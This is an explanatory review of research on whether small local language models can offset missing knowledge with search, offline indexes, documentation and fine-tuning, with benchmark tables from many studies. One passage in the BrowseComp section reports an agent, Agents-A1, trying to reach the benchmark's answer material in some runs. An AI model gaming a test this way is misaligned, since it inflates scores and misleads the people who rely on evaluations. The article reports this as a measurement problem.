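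The first version took a point off for each wrong answer. The paper stated that a tier's total could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative total to zero. This favoured small models, which guess more, and flattened the line, so a slightly higher score gave a much larger estimated size. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, who often shared a name with someone else in the field. One question asked when Oxford University began, which has no agreed answer.

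Correcting both faults lowered their estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5T parameters. They don't think this is the true size either, and take the change as a sign that the method can't estimate the size of closed models. Li agreed in a reply that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models", and wrote that the work had taken about four days with AI agents and had no outside review.

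The findings that matter for local models held up. When Sturb and LawrenceC refitted the data separately for large, small, dense and mixture-of-experts models, scores still rose by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in size. At a fixed size, scores changed by at most 0.4 points a month in either direction. Total parameters still predicted knowledge better than active ones.

The numbers above come from Li's revised version, which doesn't deduct points for wrong answers and leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. Its estimates of a model's size from its score have a threefold uncertainty in each direction, so GPT-5.5's range runs from 1.5T to 15T. In points, the same uncertainty means that nine models in ten score within about 8 points of what their size predicts, which is much less than a gap of 25 points.

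The revised version still has a weakness. Li's fit excludes models that refuse unusually often and models that later training had damaged, so the R² of 0.91 applies to models largely free of these problems. Hermes 3, with 405B parameters, scored 45.6%, a point below Gemma 3 27B. A large model can hold more facts, but poor training can keep it from learning them or make them hard to retrieve.

### Refusals and lucky guesses

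The revised scoring treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a cautious model appears to know less than it does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The newer model declined 85% of the tier-5 questions, compared with 15% for the older one. The lower score probably doesn't mean that the newer model knows 30% less, so Li treats the scores of cautious models as lower bounds.

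Guessing has the opposite effect, because a lucky answer earns full marks. SmolLM2-360M, with 360 million parameters, got 18% of the tier-7 questions right, close to GPT-5.5's 20%. The smaller model can't hold nearly as many facts, so tier-7 scores must reflect luck as well as memory. Several frontier models often decline to answer and several small ones nearly always guess, so these two errors probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

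### Do obscure facts matter?

Goedecke's opponents would object that hardly anyone needs to know where the Bolshaya Khopa ends. Every question in the three hardest tiers is about either a Wikidata entry or a computer science researcher, and 43% are about researchers. Someone who uses a local model to tidy up emails will never notice that it can't answer such questions. On this view, it is a good use of a small model's limited space to leave out obscure facts.

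This is right for much work, but small models also miss facts that aren't obscure. Qwen3.5-27B misses one in six questions in tier 3, which includes the year of the Camp David Accords, and half the questions in tier 4.

Li compared the models' answers with public measures of fame and concluded that whether a model keeps a fact depends on how often the training text states it, not on how important it is. Among well-known places and institutions, the models gave the correct name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time, because most pages that mention a famous bridge don't mention when it opened. The models recognised researchers known for a widely used piece of software at least 86% of the time, regardless of how often other papers cited them. A local building rule or the settings of an old machine might be essential to one person but appear on only a handful of pages.

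Every model, including frontier ones, needs a way to look up the rarest facts. Claude Fable 5.2 fails to answer about a fifth of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, and no model in Li's results gets more than 28% of tier 7 right. But small models need to look up facts more often. On tier-4 questions, GPT-5.5 would need to look up one answer in 25, and Qwen3.5-27B half of them.

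## Can search supply the facts a small model does not hold?

Search can supply most facts that a web page states plainly. On questions that ask for one such fact, small models with search come within a few points of much larger systems. They fall behind when a question takes many searches. In a test that gave a local model and a large cloud model the same search tools, the local model trailed by 8 to 33 points.

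### How a search agent works

A search agent runs the same loop as a coding agent, with a search engine as its main tool. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, use the example of a question about the birth country of the director of the film *The Great Silence*. To answer it, the agent has to do six things:

1. Notice that a fact is missing. The question doesn't name the director.
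2. Write a query, such as "Who is the director of the film *The Great Silence*?"
3. Choose sources. The search tool returns passages, and the model has to judge which ones are relevant and reliable.
4. Extract the fact. The director was Sergio Corbucci.
5. Combine it with the question. The agent now needs Corbucci's birthplace, so it goes back to step 2 with a new query and finds that Corbucci was born in Italy.
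6. Stop and answer. If the model keeps going, the harness ends the run after a set number of turns.

Qwen3-32B answered correctly after two searches, while Qwen3-1.7B did not search. The smaller model first named Sergio Leone as the director, then switched to Corbucci and guessed from the name that Corbucci was Spanish.

### Guessing instead of searching

Liu and colleagues found that small models search less than large ones, even though small models know less and should search more. On HotpotQA, the 1.7B model made 1.72 searches per question and the 32B model made 3.02. Some of the missing searches were malformed tool calls that the harness couldn't detect. In other cases the model answered from memory.

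Training the small model to imitate the larger one's successful runs helped only a little. Of 66 questions that the 32B model answered correctly and the trained 1.7B model still got wrong, 33 involved false facts from memory or a failure to rely on search results, 23 involved too little searching or poor results, and only 13 involved faulty reasoning. (Some errors had more than one cause.) The 32B model doesn't look up facts it already holds, so a small model that copies it learns to skip searches for facts it lacks.

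Liu and colleagues therefore trained the small model only on runs in which the 32B model looked everything up, discarding any that contained phrases such as "I remember". The table shows the word overlap between each model's answers and the correct ones.

| Test | 1.7B, untrained | 1.7B, imitating 32B | 1.7B, always searching | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 50.6 | 53.2 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
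| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 47.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| MuSiQue | 22.9 | 25.4 | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| Frames | 15.2 | 16.7 | 25.2 | 36.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 3.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 21.0 |

The small model nearly caught up on the first three tests, which need only a few linked facts. BrowseComp-Plus is much harder. Its questions describe an obscure answer through several indirect clues, so the answer is easy to check but takes many searches to find. On this test, the small model scored less than half as much as the 32B model.

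The small model also had help from Qwen3-32B, which read the search results and passed on short summaries. Someone running only a 1.7B model would not have these summaries.

Searching only when unsure would save time, but the model must be able to judge which answers it knows. When Liu and colleagues let each model answer from memory the 10% of queries it was most confident about, the 32B model lost 0.6 points and the small model lost 15.0. Some very small models, such as LFM3-1.7B, are more cautious, but searching every time is safer for an ordinary small model.

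### Weak queries and bad sources

A model can miss a fact that is easy to find if its search query is poor. In *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026), models of 400M to 3.3B parameters answered more questions correctly when a 30B model wrote their queries.

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested how agents handle bad sources. It replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a new document for each query, with controlled levels of trustworthiness, relevance and accuracy. Twelve systems answered 400 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus.

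When every document was off-topic, Search-R1, a 7B model trained to search, answered 79.2% of the questions wrong, up from 19.5% with good documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano more often declined to answer or kept searching until they ran out of calls. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because SpiqaDR, a 3B agent, also declined 38.0% of the questions, up from 8.5%. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that training matters more, since models rewarded only for correct answers never learn to decline.

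Obvious signs that a site was unreliable had almost no effect on Search-R1, which answered 78 to 80% of the questions correctly whether the pages came from reputable sites or known fake-news ones. The fake-news pages still contained the right facts, so ignoring the warning signs didn't lower its accuracy in this test, but it could on the open web.

### Can a small model use the text it finds?

The strongest evidence against small models with search comes from Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*. Pandey gave models of 360M to 7B parameters 1,000 questions, first without any text and then with passages from Wikipedia. Retrieval can help with questions a model would have got wrong, but it can also distract the model from answers it already knew. Pandey adds up the two effects:

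net effect = share of unknown questions × points gained on them − share of known questions × points lost on them

The 7B model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without help, so 81.5% were unknown. Passages from an ordinary search raised its score on the unknown questions from 0 to 8.0%, and lowered its score on the known ones from 100% to 48.8%, a loss of 51.2 points:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 points

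The model did worse with search than without it. It gained 8.0 points on the unknown questions but would have needed 11.6 to break even. The last row of the table shows the result when Pandey supplied a passage that was certain to contain the answer.

| Model | Known without help | Gain on unknown | Loss on known | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6 | 64.0 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6% | 6.2 | 53.6 | −1.9 |
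| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | 8.0 | 51.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answer in the passage | 18.5% | 14.6 | 41.6 | +4.2 |

Even when given a passage containing the answer, the 7B model missed 85% of the questions whose answers it didn't already know. In 61% of its failures, the reply had nothing to do with the passage. In another 24%, the model hedged or refused. In a smaller trial with the 3B model, telling the model to use the passage only if it was helpful made little difference.

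The test makes small models look worse than they would be in practice, for several reasons. Scoring required an exact match, and accepting longer or partly matching answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The search was also poor, with the answer in the top five passages for only 10 to 16% of the questions. The models date from 2024, had no special training for search, and read a fixed set of passages instead of running a search loop. The harm from distracting text is probably real, since Llama 3.1 8B also did worse with search, but the test doesn't show how large it is in newer models.

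Newer studies suggest that small models now use supplied text much better, though these studies don't exactly repeat the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues took questions that the 32B model had answered correctly and gave Qwen3-1.7B the evidence the larger model had found. The small model answered 74.7% of them correctly. The evidence was a set of short summaries, so it was easier to use than raw passages.

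*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested more recent models on raw text. Each of its 9,045 questions asks for a list of 3 to 10 items, such as the awards a film was nominated for in certain years. Simple questions ask for a plain list, and complex ones also ask for details about each item. The models answered first from memory and then with the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Scores run from 0 to 100, and models lose points for both missing and invented items.

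| Model | From memory | With the page | With the page, simple | With the page, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 | 43.7 | 28.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.8 | 47.7 | 52.2 | 41.1 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 15.8 | 63.5 | 67.8 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 82.8 |

The page cut Gemma 4 31B's gap to Opus from 18.6 points to 4.2. Ministral 3 3B's gap grew from 31.3 points to 47.1, because Opus made better use of the page. The smallest models also lost the most on complex questions, which required combining facts from several columns of a table.

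A model of around 30B parameters can read a page almost as well as a large one, while a 3B model misses much of what is on it. But the test skips the first three steps of the search loop, because the models are given the page.

### Stopping too early or too late

A model can also stop searching before it has enough evidence. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave a local model, Qwen3.8-27B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same search tools. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the local model averaged 13.8 searches and found 39% of the relevant articles, while GPT-5.4 averaged 41.7 searches and found 58%.

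Other models search for too long. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 40 tool calls per question. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and answered 16.5% correctly. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and answered 34.5% correctly.

A small model that can search may still be limited by how much text it can hold at once. According to *LiteResearcher* (2026), which describes a 4B search agent, BrowseComp questions often require reading more than 20 pages, which frequently fills the agent's 128,000-token context window.

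### Small models trained to search

Small models with search do well on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. *Lucy* (2025) describes a 1.7B model that answered 78.3% correctly with web search, against 42.6% for OpenAI's much larger o1 from memory. The agent in *InfoAgent* (2025), which has under 15B parameters, reached 90.4%, close to the 93.6% scored by Kimi-Researcher, a proprietary search agent. On this benchmark, search has removed nearly all of the disadvantage of holding fewer facts.

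The same InfoAgent model scored only 15.3% on BrowseComp, but small models have since improved quickly on that test too. In February 2026, *RE-TRAC* reported 30.0% for a 4B model. In October, *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reported 49.0% for a 4B model and 61.6% for a 9B model.

Glasseek's 9B model began as Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 18.3% in the same harness. The team had agents write practice questions about obscure targets, using clues that each fit many answers but together identified one. If a test agent solved a question too easily, the team's software made the clues vaguer. Fine-tuning on recorded runs raised the score to about 55%, and reinforcement learning added another 6 points. Reinforcement learning helped only when the harness shortened the history and the training accounted for this. Without shortening, long searches overflowed the context window and the score fell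 to 47%.

The trained 9B model came close to GPT-5.2's 65.8% and beat an untrained Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 52.0%. GPT-5.2 beat the trained model on three of six tests, and Gemini 3 Pro beat it on three of the five tests for which Gemini had a score, although Pang and colleagues write that their model outperforms frontier proprietary agents on almost all the tests. The scores for these two closed models come from other reports that used different harnesses, and both models were nearly a year old. The far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.4%.

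BrowseComp scores also have two sources of error. Agents sometimes find the test's answers online. The open-weight agent Agents-A1 tried to reach benchmark material in 11.2% of its runs, and its score fell from 63.4% to 58.3% when Pang and colleagues blocked access. Large models can also know the answers already. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions without searching, compared with an average of 1.5% for models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A model that can guess a likely answer only needs to check it, which is far easier than finding it from the clues. The knowledge stored in a model's weights therefore makes search more effective, and a better search tool can't give a small model that advantage.

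### New facts that no model has stored

EvoBrowseComp reduces both problems by using questions whose final answers depend on facts published since the start of 2026. The table shows the share of its 400 English questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Total parameters | With web tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 25.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 29.2% | 0.8% |
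| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 29.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 42.0% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not published | 46.2% | 9.0% |

Without tools, size made no difference among the Qwen models, since none of them had stored the answers. With tools, the largest Qwen model scored 17 points higher than the 27B model. Most of that gap must come from searching and reasoning better, or from background knowledge that helps with the clues.

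Larger models don't always score higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 16.5%, less than the 27B model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many runs in which it reached the limit on tool calls. Human volunteers with a browser and up to two hours per question solved only 24% of the English questions they tried, about the same as Qwen3.5-27B.

### A local and a cloud model with the same search tools

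Vuong and colleagues make the closest comparison between a local model and a large cloud model, because both models searched the same fixed document collections with the same tools. Their harness, CORE, searches long passages but returns only the most relevant snippet from each. The model can ask for the surrounding text, and the harness replaces repeated snippets with short references. The table shows the share of correct answers.

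| Collection | Questions | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 web documents | 830 | 87.1% | 94.9% | 7.8 points |
| 6 million Wikipedia articles | 232 | 34.1% | 51.3% | 17.2 points |
| 553 million web documents | 57 | 35.1% | 68.4% | 33.3 points |

The gap widened as the collection grew, probably because larger collections contain more misleading documents. That makes good queries and persistence matter more. The three sets also contain different questions, and the last has only 57, so collection size may not be the only cause. By November 2026, GPT-5.4 was no longer one of the strongest models, so the gap to the frontier was probably larger.

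Most of the local models' score came from search. Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, a local model trained for search, answered 4.6% of the questions on the smallest collection without tools, 80.1% with CORE, and 62.6% with a plainer search tool that returned whole passages.

A better harness helped the cloud model too. Compared with OpenResearcher, an open-source search harness, CORE raised Qwen3.8-27B's scores on the three collections by 6.4, 8.2 and 12.3 points, and GPT-5.4's by 3.5, 8.6 and 12.3. The gap between the two models shrank by about 3 points on the smallest collection and hardly changed on the other two.

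### Teaching a model to search from the start

Most search agents learn to search only after their main training on ordinary text. Ponkshe and colleagues instead include searches in the main training, a method they call search-native pretraining.

1. A small helper model reads the document and marks places where a search would help predict the next words, such as just before "May 1265".
2. It writes a query based only on the text before that point, since a model in use can't see what comes next.
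3. A search program looks up the query in an index of 134 million web documents and inserts the most relevant sentences.
4. The new model trains on the expanded text. It learns to predict the document and the queries, but not the inserted results, so it has no reason to memorise them.

The team trained models of 360M to 3.3B parameters from scratch this way, along with conventional models that used the same amount of computing. When both could search, the 1.4B search-trained model matched or beat the conventional 3.3B model on eight sets of factual questions. The smaller search-trained models kept a lead even after both kinds had further training with many search examples. Learning to search early may therefore give small models a benefit that later training doesn't fully provide.

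The method has drawbacks. Search queries and results made up about 36% of the text that the 1.4B model processed, and the search-trained models recalled fewer facts without search. They were also more likely to follow a retrieved text that contradicted their training, such as one that gave a false birth year for Einstein. This helps when what the model learned is out of date, but it also makes the model easier to mislead with a bad source.

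It is also unclear whether the method would help the best local models. When Ponkshe and colleagues gave both 3.3B models queries from the same source, the conventional one did better. They suggest that a larger model's stored knowledge and reasoning may make up for the missing training.

### Offline indexes and web services

A local user can search without the internet by storing an index, a searchable copy of a collection of documents. An offline index keeps every query private, but it can only return what it contains. Pandey's index held 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia. It didn't return the answer to any of 500 questions about obscure subjects.

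Searching more text offline takes more storage. Pandey's embedding search stores 1,024 numbers per passage. At 32 bits each, the 500,000 passages take about 2 GB, and all of English Wikipedia would take about 100 GB before compression. A keyword index avoids storing embeddings, but it found the answer less often in Pandey's tests. Offline copies also go out of date. Liu and colleagues searched a copy of Wikipedia from June 2021, which would not help with EvoBrowseComp's questions about 2026.

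Long searches also need more memory than many home computers have. In CORE, Qwen3.8-27B's context typically grew to about 160,000 tokens on the Wikipedia questions and 90,000 on the largest collection. A 24 GB graphics card has room for about 57,000 tokens with that model, so the harness would have to shorten the history during most of these runs. CORE's 4B-parameter embedding model takes another 8 GB at 16 bits, unless the user quantises it or runs it in ordinary memory.

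Web search covers far more than a local index and stays current. When Ponkshe and colleagues compared a Wikipedia index, their index of 134 million web documents and the web search service Tavily, answers were most accurate with Tavily. But a model that depends on web search can't work offline, and the search company sees its queries. Glasseek's agents rely on two outside services, Serper for Google results and Jina Reader for the text of web pages.

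*Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026) uses large models to write reference articles that the local computer stores. When a question needs an article that isn't stored, the system asks a large model to write one and gives it an expiry date. A 2B model then answers from the stored articles. Its accuracy rose from 20–33% to 60–84% on three sets of factual questions, and reusing articles cut the number of calls to the large models by more than half. The system still depends on large cloud models to cover new topics and replace expired articles.

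## Does missing knowledge also limit reasoning and coding?

Missing knowledge also limits coding, and documentation makes up for part of it. When a task uses one new or changed function, documentation brings some small models close to larger ones. When tasks combined several unfamiliar functions, a 70B model scored 18 to 31 points higher than an 8B model of the same family, even though both had exactly the documentation they needed. The experiments so far can't show how much of that gap comes from background knowledge and how much from better reasoning.

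### The case that skill and knowledge separate

Li, who wrote the quiz on obscure facts, divides a model's parameters into three parts:

parameters = facts + procedures + language

Procedures are skills such as reasoning, following instructions and using tools. On this view, better training can fit procedures and language into fewer parameters, but not facts. Models of a fixed size have improved much faster on GPQA Diamond than on Li's quiz, which fits this view. If so, a local model could use most of its parameters for procedures and search for facts. Karpathy calls such a model a "cognitive core".

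But the equation doesn't give the sizes of the three parts, and a model may not store them separately. GPQA's questions also require scientific knowledge, so a rising score doesn't measure procedures alone.

### The case that they don't

Suppose a model has to write code that stores users' passwords. An experienced programmer knows to scramble them with a deliberately slow function, because a fast one lets a thief try billions of guesses a second. A model that lacks this fact has no reason to look it up. It might search for how to scramble text, find an accurate page about a fast function, and write code that passes every test but is still unsafe.

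Knowledge also helps with recognising a wrong result. Someone who doesn't know that a simple database query takes milliseconds won't see a two-second query as a fault. Knowledge helps with choosing a design too, because a model can only compare the options it can think of or find.

Defenders of small models can reply that this is common knowledge, which a 27B model mostly has and Karpathy's core would keep. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a model can learn to reason well without rarer knowledge.

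### Trading training text for search

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how far search can replace training. They trained models of six sizes, from 30M to 3B parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They set aside up to 20 billion tokens of other text from the same collection as a searchable store. For each question, a search program put the five most relevant passages in the prompt. They then calculated how many extra training tokens would have improved the model as much as the store did.

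A token in the search store replaced more than one token of training only when the model had already seen about 5 training tokens per parameter (95% interval 2.9 to 6.4). Real local models are far above that ratio. An 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen 1,875 per parameter, more than ten times the highest ratio in the study. But search can be an efficient substitute for training and still bring only a small gain, and the benefit per stored token had largely levelled off by 3B parameters.

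The benefit of search also depended on the kind of question. On factual questions, a retrieved passage sometimes supplied the missing date. One model dated the election of Australia's first prime minister to 1977 without search and to 1901 with it. Search made almost no difference on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, or on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, even with better queries. For the maths problems, search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, which don't help with arithmetic.

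Search raised the probability of the correct answer most in the smaller models, but it raised accuracy most in the larger, more heavily trained ones on all six multiple-choice tests. The measures differ because a retrieved passage can make the correct answer more likely than before without making it more likely than the wrong ones. Accuracy matters more to a user, so the accuracy result counts against the idea that search mainly helps small models.

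The study supports half of the cognitive-core argument, that text can replace stored facts but not the ability to do arithmetic. It doesn't test the other half, that a model can learn that ability without the facts, because it only used models trained on ordinary web text, which contained both.

### Coding with new and changed libraries

A software library is a package of ready-made functions that programs call by name. The function names and the order of their inputs are arbitrary, so coding with an unfamiliar library is a good test of how missing knowledge affects practical work.

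In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 270 changes to popular Python libraries, all made after the models' training data ended. For each change, the models had to write a short program using the changed function, given a brief description of the change either alone or with the official documentation. The table shows the share of all 270 tasks in which the program used the change and ran without an error, calculated from the paper's counts.

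| Model | Description only | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 27% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 30% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 42% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 28% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 40% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini (size not published) | 57% | 72% |

Documentation removed nearly all of the difference between the 7B and 33B classes. The 1.5B model stayed 25 points behind its 32B relative, so a model seems to need a minimum size to use documentation well. The test is lenient because a program can run and still do the wrong thing. The models are also one to three years old.

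*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harder tasks, many of which need several functions together. The tasks used two Python libraries from 2024, ndonnx and numba-cuda, that the models hardly knew. In the runs with documentation, each prompt described exactly the functions the task required, so a poor search couldn't lower the score. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

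| Model | ndonnx, no documentation | ndonnx, with documentation | numba-cuda, no documentation | numba-cuda, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.4 | 52.6 | 16.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 30.4 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.0 | 48.6 | 35.9 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 27.2 | 37.9 | 30.0 | 39.0 |

(The scores without documentation are above zero partly because ordinary Python can solve some of the tasks.)

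With documentation, the 70B Llama model's lead over the smaller one grew from 12 points to 18 on ndonnx and from 28 to 31 on numba-cuda. Size isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen's 7B coding model beat both larger models on ndonnx. Zhang and colleagues found that most failures came from misusing the functions in the prompt. In one example, the documentation required at least one input to be in the library's own format, but the model passed two ordinary ones.

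In practice the agent also has to find the right pages. Zhang and colleagues tried three search methods, which found only 4 to 23% of the functions the tasks required. Better documentation helps strong models too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieved documentation combined with automatic checks improved the code of all five models tested, including GPT-5.

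### Few facts, large differences

Some unfamiliar programming languages have very little to look up. Brainfuck, invented as a puzzle, has only eight commands. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six cloud agents on 80 short problems in each of four such languages. The agents could edit files and run their programs any number of times. Models solve nearly all of these problems in Python.

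Average scores ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4, although the same six agents score within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified. Kimi has a trillion parameters, so a large store of knowledge wasn't enough for a high score, though the agents used different harnesses, which may also have affected the results.

The strongest agents mostly didn't write Brainfuck at all. They wrote Python programs that generated it, which let them keep track of the memory with named variables. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27. They then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents:

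| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved, of 80 | With written advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

Knowing the idea didn't help without working code to build on, and Haiku couldn't use the code. This fits Goedecke's suspicion that people and models learn a technique from concrete examples. It also weakens the view that a small model needs only a good description of what it doesn't know.

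### Teaching a small model one library

Training can teach a small model a particular library or language. Zhang and colleagues had models write practice tasks from a library's documentation, discarded the tasks whose code failed, and fine-tuned the models on the rest. With no documentation in the prompt, the 7B Qwen model then solved 48.0% of the ndonnx tasks, up from 23.4%. A 3B model went from 15.9% to 41.7%, a higher score than the 671B model got with documentation. The procedure took about a day on a server with eight data-centre graphics cards. Fine-tuning on the library's source code instead made models worse, perhaps because it taught them how to write the library rather than how to use it.

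*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) did the same for FORM, a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. On a set of 100 tasks, none of the models tested (8B to 756B parameters) wrote a program that ran unless they had documentation. After fine-tuning on 4,633 examples, the 8B model wrote programs that ran 83.0% of the time. On tasks with an expected output, it matched that output exactly 18.0% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the best larger model, which had part of a syntax guide in its prompt. On two smaller and harder sets of tasks, the results were too close to tell whether the fine-tuned model or the larger ones did better.

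Each model had only one attempt per task, which understates how much documentation can help, because an agent that can run its code also learns from its errors. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a recent programming language from Huawei. An agent that explored the language's documentation and tested its own code did better than both fine-tuning and plain retrieval.

### A little-known web framework, without the internet

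Suppose a local agent has to add an admin page to a small website. The site is built on a web framework (a library for handling web requests) that the model has never seen, and the agent has no internet access.

**With the installed source code**, the agent can recover much of the missing knowledge. Python packages usually install as readable files, so it can search them for words such as "login" or "permission", find the function that restricts a page, read its inputs and default settings, and try it. At about ten tokens a line, a framework of 20,000 lines takes 200,000 tokens, more than three times what Qwen3.8-27B can hold on a 24 GB card, so the model has to guess which words the framework's developers used. Supplying the source directly may not help a small model. When Zhang and colleagues added the source code of the required functions to the documentation in the prompt, 7B and 8B models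 improved on only 4 of 16 measures.

Documentation adds little when the agent can already read the code. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) tested this on real bug reports. A local Qwen 3.6 model fixed 14 of 43 bugs with the code alone and 11 when it also had a written description of the relevant file. Several of their other tests used Django, a well-known web framework, so the models may have needed less help than they would with an obscure one.

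Documentation matters when the code doesn't reveal what its developers intended. In one of Arman and Molybog's examples, a program checked access rules in the order it received them, but it was meant to follow each rule's priority and let a refusal override a permission of equal priority. A small Gemini model failed all three attempts to add a function that followed the intended rules, but succeeded in all three when given a description of them. On an administrators' page, a mistake like this could give access to unauthorized people.

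If the framework comes only as compiled code, the model has to rely more on documentation. Arman and Molybog removed a buggy source file and asked a Gemini model to rewrite it with the bug fixed. The new files passed 8% of the tests on average when the model had only the bug report, 21% with an ordinary description and 71% with a description optimised to include every exact name, value and condition. Using a framework takes less detail than rebuilding part of it, so an ordinary manual would probably help more than the 21% suggests.

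**With neither**, the agent can still load the package, list its functions, call them, read the error messages and imitate frameworks it knows. Guessing from memory alone would fail, since the best of Zhang and colleagues' 7B and 8B models recalled the exact inputs of only 0.2% of ndonnx functions and 7% of numba-cuda functions.

In all of these cases, the model also needs knowledge beyond the framework. For example, another website can trick a logged-in administrator's browser into submitting a form, an attack called cross-site request forgery. The model can search the source for "csrf" if it has learned about this attack, but otherwise it will probably finish the page without protection, and the tests are unlikely to catch the omission.

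### Expert work outside programming

Other expert fields have much less evidence by model size. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance and natural science but not medicine or law. Agents worked with or without expert-written guides for that type of task. Across 18 pairings of model and harness, the guides raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5%.

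| Field | Tasks | Without guides | With guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% |

Missing expertise lowers scores, and written guides can supply some of it. But when agents wrote the guides themselves, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no guide. Someone who already has the expertise may have to write the guides.

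None of the 18 pairings used a model that fits on a personal computer. The best size comparison is between two DeepSeek models in the same harness. Without guides, V4-Flash (284B) scored 27.5% and V4-Pro (1.6T) scored 26.9%. With guides, V4-Pro was 5 points ahead, a gap that could be due to chance with only 87 tasks. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points from the guides.

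Other studies found larger gains for small models. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), supplied instructions raised scores on one set of professional tasks by 14.2 points for Google's small Gemma 4 E4B and by 3.1 points for GPT-5.4. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) also reports larger relative gains for the smaller models within several families. Strong models have less room to improve, so these gains don't prove that small models use instructions better. The form of the instructions also matters. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026), the 4B and 12B Gemma 3 models did best with concise instructions, and the 27B model did best with detailed ones.

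### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A small model may do worse on unfamiliar work because it lacks background knowledge or because it reasons less reliably. Comparing Llama's 8B and 70B models can't separate these causes, since the larger model has more knowledge and also reasons better.

A useful test would use an invented library that no model could already know. Models of several sizes from one family would get the same complete documentation, harness, context window, precision and number of turns, with repeated runs to measure chance. Any remaining gap could still come from differences in general programming knowledge, but not from missing facts about the library.

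Testing whether a model can learn skills without storing facts would require models trained for the purpose. Two models of the same size would read the same text with the same amount of computing, but one would get no training signal from the specific names, dates and values in it. Ponkshe and colleagues did something similar when they stopped their models from learning the search results inserted in their training text. Both models would then attempt maths, coding and design tasks with search available. If the model without the facts did as well, a model of that size could learn the skills without storing the facts. If it did worse even when it could look up every fact, storing the facts was part of learning the skills.

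Ponkshe and colleagues' results don't settle this, because their main comparison used factual questions. The experiment would also take a lot of computing at the relevant model sizes. Singh and colleagues used about 15,000 GPU hours to train and test models of at most 3B parameters, and a 27B model needs at least nine times as much computing for the same text.

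## Which work can a local model take over, and at what cost?

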